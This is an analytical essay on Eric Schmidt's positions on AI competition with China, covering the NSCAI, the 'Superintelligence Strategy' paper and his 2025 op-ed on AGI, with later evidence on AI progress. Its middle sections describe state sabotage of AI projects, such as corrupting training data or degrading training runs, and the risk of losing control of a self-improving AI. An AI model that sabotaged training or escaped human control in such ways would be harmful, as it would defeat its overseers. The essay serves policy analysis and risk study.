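# Eric Schmidt on the AI race with China and the pursuit of AGI

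## What did Eric Schmidt argue about AI and China before August 2025?

Eric Schmidt is an American technology executive who ran Google from 2001 to 2011 and later did much to persuade Washington that the United States is in a decisive competition with China over artificial intelligence (AI). He chaired a federal commission on the subject and founded a think tank to continue its work. In March 2025 he co-wrote a strategy paper that treats AI far beyond human ability as a matter of national survival. In August 2025, he and the technology analyst Selina Xu argued in *The New York Times* that Silicon Valley should stop fixating on such AI and learn from China's focus on using existing technology. Whether that was a reversal depends on his earlier position, which involved more than a race with China.

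Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary and Schmidt has used a much more demanding one. Superintelligence means AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Recursive self-improvement means AI building better AI, which then builds still better AI. It is the usual explanation of how AGI might quickly become superintelligence. Export controls here are the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

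### From Google's China business to a federal commission

Schmidt at first favored doing business in China. When Google opened a censored search engine there in 2006, he defended the decision, arguing that serving Chinese users under restrictions was better than not serving them at all. In January 2010 Google disclosed that hackers in China had broken into its systems. Co-founder Sergey Brin wanted to stop censoring results, while Schmidt, according to press accounts at the time, argued that doing business in China would help to open the country up. Brin prevailed, and that March Google redirected its mainland users to an uncensored site in Hong Kong. By 2013 Schmidt had become more critical, and *The New Digital Age*, which he wrote with Jared Cohen, described China as the most prolific hacker of foreign companies.

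Schmidt's government work began at the Pentagon, where he chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. He later chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress set up in 2018 with 15 members from technology companies, universities and national security. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman, and executives of Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and Oracle also had seats.

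The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. Schmidt and Work wrote in the NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." The NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* said that the government was neither organising nor investing to win against a committed competitor, and that small adjustments to research budgets would not be enough. VentureBeat reported that Schmidt called for "more money, more talent, stronger leadership."

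ETCentric's *National Security Commission on AI Pinpoints Chinese Threat* puts the main spending figure in the commission's 756-page report at $40 billion. The commission wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026, which would have brought it close to spending on biomedical research. It proposed that the Pentagon spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and buy new technology faster. It also wanted green cards for everyone who completed an AI doctorate at an accredited American university.

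The commission addressed China mainly through chip policy. It recommended that Washington control exports of chipmaking equipment, both alone and jointly with allies, according to Abdelhady's *Federal AI Panel May Guide New Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*. The equipment matters more than any single shipment of chips, because a country that cannot buy it has great difficulty making advanced chips of its own. The Financial Express' *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, a Reuters story, described the aim as tightening "choke points" in the supply chain. The commission sought a two-generation lead over China in chip manufacturing, with a tax credit to help American producers keep it.

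In a talk published in May 2026 as *The Future of Technology and AI*, Schmidt said he had strongly supported restricting China's access to AI hardware and had worked with both the Trump and Biden administrations to do it. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment in October 2022. Washington moved more slowly on the commission's agenda as a whole, and by December 2024 Congress and the executive branch had carried out about a fifth of its recommendations.

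Accounts of Schmidt as a hawk tend to omit two of the commission's positions. First, it did not want a full break with China. In a passage that Xu Klein quoted in the *South China Morning Post*, the commissioners wrote that the United States could compete without ending joint AI research or cutting off all trade in technology. Second, the commission cared about using AI as well as inventing it. In its interim report of November 2019, it called the adoption of AI an urgent imperative for national security, and in its 2021 executive summary, it faulted the government for being unready to adopt AI quickly.

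### A permanent campaign, with room for cooperation

The commission dissolved on 1 October 2021. Four days later Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank funded through his family's foundation, and many of the commission's staff joined it. SCSP's stated mission is to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness as AI and other new technologies change the country's security, economy and society. Its goal was to position the country to win the technological and economic competition by 2030. SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, which Henry Kissinger, later secretary of state, led for the Rockefeller family in the 1950s. Kissinger was Schmidt's friend and co-author, and *How former Google CEO Eric Schmidt is motivated by Henry Kissinger* (Blum, 2026) presents him as a reason Schmidt has kept working past 70.

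SCSP also brings together the technology industry and the military. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* (Goldman, 2025) describes drones flying above a crowd of technology executives and soldiers at its AI+ Expo in Washington in June 2025. Schmidt has business interests in this area too. In October 2022 CNBC reported that he had helped to write AI legislation in Washington without publicly disclosing his investments in AI start-ups. In March 2025 he became chief executive of Relativity Space, a rocket company. He has therefore not been a disinterested adviser, though that doesn't settle whether his arguments are right.

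Schmidt gave the fullest statement of his own views from these years in *AI, Great Power Competition & National Security* (Schmidt, 2022), an essay in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. He warned that China could overtake the United States as the world's leading AI power within a decade and was already ahead in some applications. His argument did not involve AGI. He worried instead about Chinese-run digital platforms that other countries might come to depend on, automated cyberattacks, personal data that a rival could use to manipulate individuals, and reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips.

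In the same essay, Schmidt called on rivals to explore limits on destructive or unpredictable military AI "even as they compete". He thought formal arms control might be too ambitious, and if so, he wanted confidence-building measures. He said either would be hard because inspectors can count nuclear warheads and know their yields, whereas anyone can copy a trained AI system and run it on fairly small machines, and nobody had a good way to prove that one was absent. He therefore proposed modest first steps. Washington should talk to Beijing and Moscow so that each side knew in general terms what the others were doing. It should also publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, then ask other states to do the same.

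In 2022, Schmidt wanted "purposeful decoupling" in areas with clear military uses, and continued commerce and joint science elsewhere. He wanted export controls to be targeted. He favored competition within limits and acknowledged that verification would be difficult, an issue that came up again three years later.

### "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025 Schmidt published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which researches catastrophic risks, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They propose handling advanced AI the way the great powers learned to handle nuclear weapons, through deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is the original part and the most disputed.

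The argument starts with what a state could do if it alone had superintelligence. The system would speed up all military research at once, so its owner might find several decisive weapons before anyone else found one. The paper distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could defeat rivals in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear even those, and could decide whether its rivals survived. It might reach that position by learning to locate every hidden submarine and mobile missile launcher, for example, or by building missile defences that worked.

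*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state could pull far ahead of close rivals through what it calls an intelligence recursion, a form of recursive self-improvement in which many AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. It gives the example of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed and is copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper also warns that, with current safeguards, losing control of a full-speed recursion is "highly likely and the default".

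Put those two claims together and a rival government has no good outcome to wait for. If the leading state loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. Either way the rival has a reason to act before the project is finished, and the authors list its options in rising order of severity:

- spying on AI developers' staff, devices and offices;
- covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or quietly degrading a training run so that the finished model disappoints;
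- open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them;
- physical strikes on the same targets;
- wider hostilities, including threats against assets that have nothing to do with AI.

They argue that defences against these threats are poor. Missiles can reach data centres above ground. Building the centres underground would take three to five times as long and push costs into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and it would not protect them from insiders or hackers.

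Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state has little reason to bid for AI dominance if it expects rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each side could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker. They say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but that states need to maintain it. They recommend that states make clear which acts of sabotage would follow which provocations, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that let rivals tell an ordinary commercial service from a dangerous project. They also recommend that states refrain from fortifying their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences to keep both superpowers vulnerable.

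The claim that MAIM already exists is the weakest part of the argument. The closest the paper comes to a precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. "Superintelligence Strategy" also notes that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. This history shows that governments consider preventive sabotage but sometimes decide to accept the new weapon.

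If the reasoning holds, it rules out the most obvious American policy. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The paper rejects this idea, and Fortune (2025) led its coverage with that rejection. The paper's objection is mainly strategic. It argues that a giant computing complex in the desert would be visible from space and open to attack, and that Beijing would not accept Washington's preparations to gain permanent superiority over it. Many of the researchers the project would need are Chinese citizens, so strict secrecy would drive them away. The paper presents the possible outcomes as a tree that branches on whether China sabotages the project, who gets ahead, whether the recursion stays under control and whether it yields a decisive weapon. Only one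 branch ends in American victory, and most of the others end in escalation or human extinction.

They also reject leaving AI companies unrestricted, which they say would put dangerous capabilities in the hands of terrorists, and a voluntary pause, which they say would fail because militaries want the capabilities that would trigger it. They do not renounce superintelligence, and the paper closes with the hope that, in a calmer and richer world, states could supervise a slow recursion together and share the benefits.

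### Chips, terrorists and the value of adoption

Nonproliferation, the second part of the strategy, is aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming each buyer, inspectors would check the chips' locations against the records, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled. Companies would have to guard their model weights, the trained parameters of a finished AI system. They also want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with expert-level virology skills. Once a model's weights are public, anyone can download it, run it and remove its safeguards, and no one can recall it.

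The NSCAI's stated purpose for export controls in 2021 was different: to keep China two generations behind. The 2025 paper still objects to chip smuggling into China and supports keeping the West's hardware advantage, but it also expresses hope that Beijing will guard its own chips, as Washington wanted Russia to guard its uranium. It concedes that American companies could not keep their secrets from a determined superpower without crippling themselves.

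The third part of "Superintelligence Strategy", on competitiveness, focuses least on superintelligence. The paper argues that "successful AI adoption will be a determining factor in national strength" and gives the example of the tank, which Britain introduced in the First World War and Germany used more systematically in the Second. It calls for domestic AI chip factories, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could cut off the West's supply, and for a drone industry that does not depend on Chinese parts. It also calls for easier immigration for AI scientists and legal rules for AI agents, the systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The August op-ed's emphasis on diffusion, the spread of existing AI into firms, public services and products, was already present in this part, though it ranked third behind deterrence and nonproliferation.

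### Would the threat of sabotage deter anyone?

Iskander Rehman, a RAND Corporation political scientist who is thanked in the paper's acknowledgements, and his colleagues questioned why a state would give up its superintelligence project under threat of sabotage. It would lose the project either way, so the punishment would be no worse than compliance. David Abecassis made a similar point.

If sabotage succeeds with probability *p*, a state that races has a 1 − *p* chance of winning the prize but must pay for the attempt, while a state that halts is certain to get nothing. When the prize is dominance over the world, even a small chance of avoiding sabotage may look worth the money. Deterrence then requires either that sabotage be almost certain to work or that it carry some penalty beyond the loss of the programme.

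Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in September, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to continue. (Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, had helped prepare the original paper.) They argued that threats tied specifically to an intelligence recursion could push the state towards slower and safer methods. It would also have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, leaving less for research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would know its intentions and could justify "sober next steps". They added that they did not believe a state facing all this would continue regardless of the consequences.

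The first two replies weaken the claim from preventing a bid for dominance to slowing it and changing its course. That is still useful, but it is less than "assured" implies. The third reply does meet the objection, since it adds a penalty beyond the lost programme. But that penalty comes from the upper end of the escalation ladder, where the paper places physical strikes and wider hostilities, so the threat is most persuasive when it would be most dangerous to carry out.

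### How close did he think AGI was?

These arguments matter more if superintelligence is near, and in the spring of 2025 Schmidt was telling audiences that it was. On 10 April he spoke at the AI+ Biotechnology Summit in Washington, which SCSP co-hosted and later released as a podcast episode, *Dr. Eric Schmidt on AI, Biotech, and Global Competition* (2025). According to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, he expected AI programmers to replace the vast majority of human ones within a year and superintelligence to arrive within about six. An unofficial transcription, *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, quotes him as saying that AGI would come "within three to five years", or between 2028 and 2030.

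Schmidt defined AGI as a system as smart as the smartest mathematician, physicist, artist, writer, thinker and politician, a much higher bar than matching people at most mental work. He kept a little distance from the forecast, calling it the "San Francisco Consensus" and joking that everyone who believed it lived there and that it might be something in the water. Still, he told the same audience that AI was "underhyped, not overhyped".

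The forecast seems inconsistent with the paper he had just published, "Superintelligence Strategy". An appendix to a version dated 14 April, four days after the talk, calls the term AGI "not very useful" because AI is too uneven for there to be a clear finish line. The appendix says governments should instead watch for three specific abilities: advanced cyberattack, expert virology and fully autonomous AI research.

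In an essay for *The Wall Street Journal*, published a few months before the August op-ed, Schmidt predicted that AI systems working at the level of the world's top scientists would arrive soon, "likely by the end of the decade". He expected them to speed up drug discovery, personalise education and run whole companies. The "magic" would begin if AI could train itself on data it had generated, needing only electricity to keep improving. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who credits Schmidt with great influence on American policy, quoted the essay in "The twilight of tech unilateralism", published in his newsletter, *Programmable Mutter*. The self-training Schmidt described is narrower than the fully automated research in "Superintelligence Strategy", but both are feedback loops. Schmidt's essay presented the loop as promising a renaissance of knowledge, while "Superintelligence Strategy"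 treated it as something that might justify an attack on a data centre.

By July he was giving a somewhat longer timetable. RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, a summary of his keynote at a technology conference, gives the San Francisco Consensus as about three years to a transformed world and Schmidt's personal estimate as about six. Fortune (2025) reported that in July he saw the supply of electricity as the biggest challenge in achieving and using superintelligence.

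## What did the August 2025 op-ed say, and how was it received?

Schmidt wrote the op-ed with Selina Xu, who leads work on China and AI policy in his private office. She used to report on China for Bloomberg News, according to *Selina Xu*, a short biography from Tech Policy Press. A little over three weeks before the op-ed appeared, the two visited the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and some of the op-ed's evidence came from that trip.

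### What Schmidt said in Shanghai

At the conference's opening ceremony, Schmidt spoke with Harry Shum, a former executive vice-president of Microsoft. China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) reports that he praised China's progress in AI over the previous two years and urged the two countries to cooperate in keeping the world stable and AI under human control. He repeated Kissinger's idea that two sides with common goals can reach agreement, and recalled that diplomatic relations between Washington and Beijing had also started from nothing. China Daily is state-owned and had reason to emphasize his friendly remarks, but they are consistent with what Schmidt had written for American readers in 2022.

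He wanted the two governments to settle whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, copy itself and learn on its own. The last two abilities are close to the runaway self-improvement that worried him in "Superintelligence Strategy". He noted that most of China's leading models, unlike America's, are open-weight, so anyone can download them. Schmidt, who had backed the open-source Android system at Google, thought openness let more people contribute, but he repeated the paper's warning that users can remove such a model's safeguards. Less than a month before he told Silicon Valley to stop obsessing over superhuman AI, he told a Chinese audience that the dangers of very capable AI called for negotiation.

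### The argument of the op-ed

In *Silicon Valley Needs to Stop Obsessing Over Superhuman A.I.*, Schmidt and Xu (2025) begin by acknowledging that nobody knows how soon AGI will come. They use the term loosely, sometimes to mean AI that surpasses people. Schmidt and Xu argue that Silicon Valley's infatuation with AGI is alienating the general public and, worse, causing companies to overlook good uses of the AI they already have. They warn that a country "solely fixated" on AGI could fall behind China.

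They start with cost, writing that a single data centre can cost more than $100 billion and that Meta and others have offered AI researchers signing bonuses above $100 million. They cite reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was spending $1 billion a month. They also cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who expected training a leading model to cost $10 billion or even $100 billion within two years.

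The bet on AGI is large, but these sums don't show that it takes much away from practical uses, because the same data centres also run the models that hospitals and software firms rely on today. The complaint is more convincing about people, because a researcher who takes a nine-figure bonus to work on AGI is probably not building software for clinics.

Schmidt and Xu concede that AI already beats the average person at many mental tasks and writes code about as well as a junior developer. But they see no clear scientific path to intelligence beyond human level. They cite a survey of AI researchers, a worry that gains from larger models and more data may taper off, and experts who think AGI will need something beyond large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots.

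Chinese companies, in their account, are concentrating on practical uses of AI. They have put it into the messaging and payments app WeChat, and into hospitals, electric cars and home appliances. Farmers enter competitions to improve AI tools for the harvest. Quark, an app made by the e-commerce company Alibaba, became China's most downloaded AI assistant, partly because it can help with medical diagnosis. In 2024 the government started the AI+ initiative, a national programme to embed AI across the economy.

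They conclude from this that people in China are more optimistic about AI because they see it at work. They describe grandparents and small children at the Shanghai conference marvelling at the displays and playing with humanoid robots. But visitors to an AI exhibition are a poor sample of 1.4 billion people, and the causation could run the other way, since a public that already liked new technology might take up AI faster.

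Their remedy is to apply the AI that already exists. They argue that many of the benefits people expect from AGI in science, education and health care are within reach of anyone who carefully refines and uses today's models. Useful products would also win over the public and start a "flywheel" of enthusiasm. They do not ask anyone to stop frontier research, and their closing line, "as the frontier advances, so should our uses of the technology", assumes that it will continue. They still warn about the danger of losing to China, and they want American companies to compete on diffusion too.

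### The survey of 475 researchers

Much of the op-ed's case against betting on AGI rests on a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society of AI researchers. Schmidt and Xu wrote that more than three-quarters of the 475 respondents thought current approaches unlikely to lead to a breakthrough, but the AAAI's question was narrower. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* reports that 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI.

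Scaling up means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers can doubt that this will be enough to reach AGI and still expect it soon if they think the laboratories will find the missing ideas. The answers therefore concern one route to AGI and give little evidence about when it will arrive, which was the uncertainty that Schmidt and Xu began with.

According to the report of AAAI's presidential panel on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025), about 20% of the 475 respondents were students. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, so people who might have seen the big companies' unreleased models were at most a small minority. The questionnaire covered many topics, and respondents chose which ones to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% took those on embodied AI (AI with a physical body,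 such as a robot), so the 76% may well describe considerably fewer than 475 people.

Other survey answers support the op-ed better than the one it used. Van der Weij notes in *Teun van der Weij’s Shortform* that 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly. In the answers on reasoning that AAAI published, 61.8% estimated that at least half the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. This is decent support for the claim that many experts want something beyond language models.

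Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* adds that 79% saw a mismatch between public perceptions of AI and the reality. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who chaired that part of the report, thought public debate accepted the hype too readily. But Henry Kautz, who chaired another chapter, told Gizmodo that most of the public and most scientists, including AI researchers, underrate the best systems because their impressions lag a year or two behind the technology. If Kautz is right, the survey, published in March 2025, may not have reflected the state of AI that August.

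### The mood after GPT-5

Schmidt and Xu published their op-ed less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people who had expected a breakthrough saw as a modest improvement. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift*, described a general retreat from the term AGI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written in January that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, but by the summer he was calling AGI "not a super-useful term". The AI researcher Andrew Ng and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, both called AGI "overhyped". Goldman placed the op-ed alongside these remarks and noted that only four months earlier Schmidt had forecast AGI within three to five years.

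Lichtenberg (2025), in *‘It’s almost tragic’*, another Fortune article, called the op-ed "widely discussed" and a significant about-face. *We’re already living in the post-A.I. future* (2025), an essay from the same week, likewise described Schmidt, a "longtime A.I. booster", as changing his position. Lichtenberg also reported an MIT finding that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing, and a fall in technology shares that took $1 trillion off the S&P 500, though he noted that fears about AI were only part of the cause of the fall.

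That last figure is also a problem for Schmidt and Xu's argument. If firms tried the existing tools and mostly got nothing from them, Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI may not have been holding adoption back. A defender of the op-ed could answer that pilots are likely to fail when the best engineers are working on something else. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

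The op-ed's message also predates the disappointment with GPT-5. *Stop Obsessing Over AGI*, published on 30 July 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, welcomes the absence of the term from the White House's new AI Action Plan. It objects that AGI has no clear definition and calls for evidence-based strategies to deploy and adopt AI. It is also more suspicious of the AI laboratories than the op-ed is, arguing that their predictions of upheaval frighten students and teachers into using AI, which brings the laboratories users, data and revenue.

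On 3 September the *Times* ran a harsher essay, *The Fever Dream of Imminent ‘Superintelligence’ Is Finally Breaking* (Marcus, 2025). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued that scaling was no longer producing large improvements. He cited as proof GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which he said had 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. AI's progress over the following year was strong evidence against his conclusion. Marcus wanted governments to regulate AI companies and fund other lines of research, such as systems that maintain an explicit model of the world or combine neural networks with symbolic logic.

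Marcus, like Schmidt, told Silicon Valley to give up an obsession, but he wrote that large language models "have never been worthy of our trust", whereas Schmidt and Xu want them used more widely. In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, which describes a later *Times* essay of his, Marcus came somewhat closer to their position by proposing that the industry build specialised tools for science, medicine and education. He still wanted to move effort away from general-purpose models, while Schmidt and Xu hoped to get more out of them.

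Other critics feared that companies were dropping the term "AGI" while still trying to build it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Goldman that some of them were still openly trying to build systems smarter than any human, which he called "dangerous" whatever the name. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, accused Altman, but not Schmidt, of disowning the term to avoid regulation.

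Writers were still drawing the op-ed's contrast between the two countries after the argument about GPT-5 had faded. In October Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who blogs about innovation, quoted a *Wall Street Journal* article headlined "China Has a Different Vision for AI. It Might Be Smarter", which contrasted America's costly rush towards AGI with a different race in China. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a reply to the op-ed.

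On 9 September, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, answered the sceptics in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (Zvi, 2025). He responded to Marcus, Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, a White House official who had declared imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". He agreed that OpenAI had botched the launch and that GPT-5 was a small step beyond o3, one of the company's previous models, but argued that it was a very large step beyond GPT-4 and on trend. OpenAI had released several intermediate models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, compared with one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so the public had already seen most of the gains before GPT-5 came out.

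Zvi also quoted the investor Paul Graham, who had found that AI insiders believe AGI needs several new discoveries but expect them to come, because discoveries have kept coming. People who think this way could have answered "unlikely" in the AAAI survey and still expected AGI within a few years. Zvi also quoted the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose view bears on the op-ed's opening premise. Greenblatt thought it matters little whether one's best guess for AGI is 6 or 15 years away. In his view, a real chance of AGI within ten years is enough to justify strong action, and uncertainty about the date does not remove that chance.

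Zvi's evidence on adoption, though, supports Schmidt and Xu. In March 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September, Zvi put the share at around 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of code that went into production. He thought Amodei had misjudged how fast the technology would spread more than what it could do.

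## Was the op-ed right about AGI and about China?

Schmidt and Xu were right that nobody knew when AGI would come, but they also made claims that can be checked against later evidence. They saw no clear scientific path past human intelligence, and this claim has become outdated the fastest. They also thought China was much less interested in AGI than Silicon Valley was, and they expected applying existing AI to bring more benefit and goodwill than trying to build better AI.

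### What AI could do by late 2026

The op-ed put AI's coding at about the level of a junior developer. The most widely used measure of this is the "time horizon" published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the agent is predicted to succeed on half of its attempts. It measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the AI works on them, since the AI is usually several times faster than a person.

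GPT-5, which came out shortly before the op-ed, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is roughly a twelvefold rise in 15 months. The multiple is imprecise because METR had switched to a new, harder set of tasks after finding that the old set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Still, 27 hours is more than three working days for a capable contractor new to the project, and the comparison with a junior developer no longer fits.

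The day after Schmidt and Xu's op-ed, Ryan Greenblatt reviewed the same measure in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by that August, which hadn't happened. But horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, against about 210 days historically. The data available at the time gave people a reason to drop the most extreme forecasts, but little support for the worry, relayed in the op-ed, that gains from larger models might be tapering off.

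Mathematics is a harder case for the op-ed than coding, because there AI has gone beyond what any person had managed. In November 2026 AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) also describes near-simultaneous proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which separated major classes of algebraic problems and settled a question open since the late 1970s. The proofs show that the permanent of a matrix, which is defined like the determinant but without the minus signs, cannot be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the matrix, although the determinant can. According to VentureBeat, human researchers still chose the agenda and supplied the initial strategies.

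A computer can check answers in coding and mathematics. Developers use this in reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever succeeded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that the method is much harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a research direction. METR tested models on some tasks of this kind. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

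Everyday work inside the AI companies seems to be messier than the benchmarks too. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of models' time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI is used in-house. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon observed at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The estimates were extrapolated from general benchmark scores, not measured by METR, so the ratios are stronger evidence against extending the trend line than against the line itself. METR has also warned that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

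By August 2025, the companies were already using a way to exceed human performance, at least where answers can be checked. Whether it also leads to better judgement is unsettled. Schmidt and Xu's doubt still applies to judgement, but they presented it as a doubt about human-level intelligence in general.

### Forecasts of AGI and what they forecast

The AAAI survey behind the op-ed covered scaling but not when AGI would arrive. Later forecasts give dates that differ by more than 20 years, partly because people are forecasting different things.

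Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and full AGI as AI that covers the whole range of human thought, including feats like devising a new scientific theory (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*). He had put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50%. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of it arriving before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

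The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published very different numbers in June 2026 in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Its panel forecast when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction). Because the definition covers every such occupation, the date depends on the last one in which AI reaches that level.

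But different definitions explain only part of the gap. Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI came at the end of 2027, full AGI would follow between 2030 and 2033 and would presumably meet the panel's test or come close. That still leaves a disagreement of about 15 years.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months. The panel also answered in April and May 2026, before the proofs of that autumn. However, I would not assume that accuracy over 18 months carries over to a forecast of 2047, and forecasters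 who underestimate progress on benchmarks may be right that some occupations will take decades to automate.

Other forecasts from 2026 predict AGI or something like it much sooner. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind's research, expects AGI within two to three years, by which he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). The AI Futures Project, a research group, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the forecast earlier because METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times. Perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI,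 which would be an early form of recursive self-improvement.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Even with a fixed test, people can disagree about the result. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next.

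### Does China care less about AGI?

The best evidence for the op-ed's account of China is in the government's own plans. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with an ageing, shrinking population. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Transformer that the plan fits the "very instrumental way" the Communist Party imagined the technology six years earlier. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* likewise calls the story of an escalating race "powerful, yet misleading".

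Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI using Silicon Valley's methods would need. This is good evidence against a Chinese Manhattan Project. It is weaker evidence that China as a whole is not pursuing AGI, because in the United States, too, private companies are building the data centres for AGI.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to reach AGI. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the Chinese government says the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads the phrase as cautious and uncommitted, which seems fair, but the plan still includes AGI. The usual Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests wide application more than superhuman intelligence. A Chinese executive who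 announces AGI as a goal may therefore mean something less dramatic than Sam Altman does.

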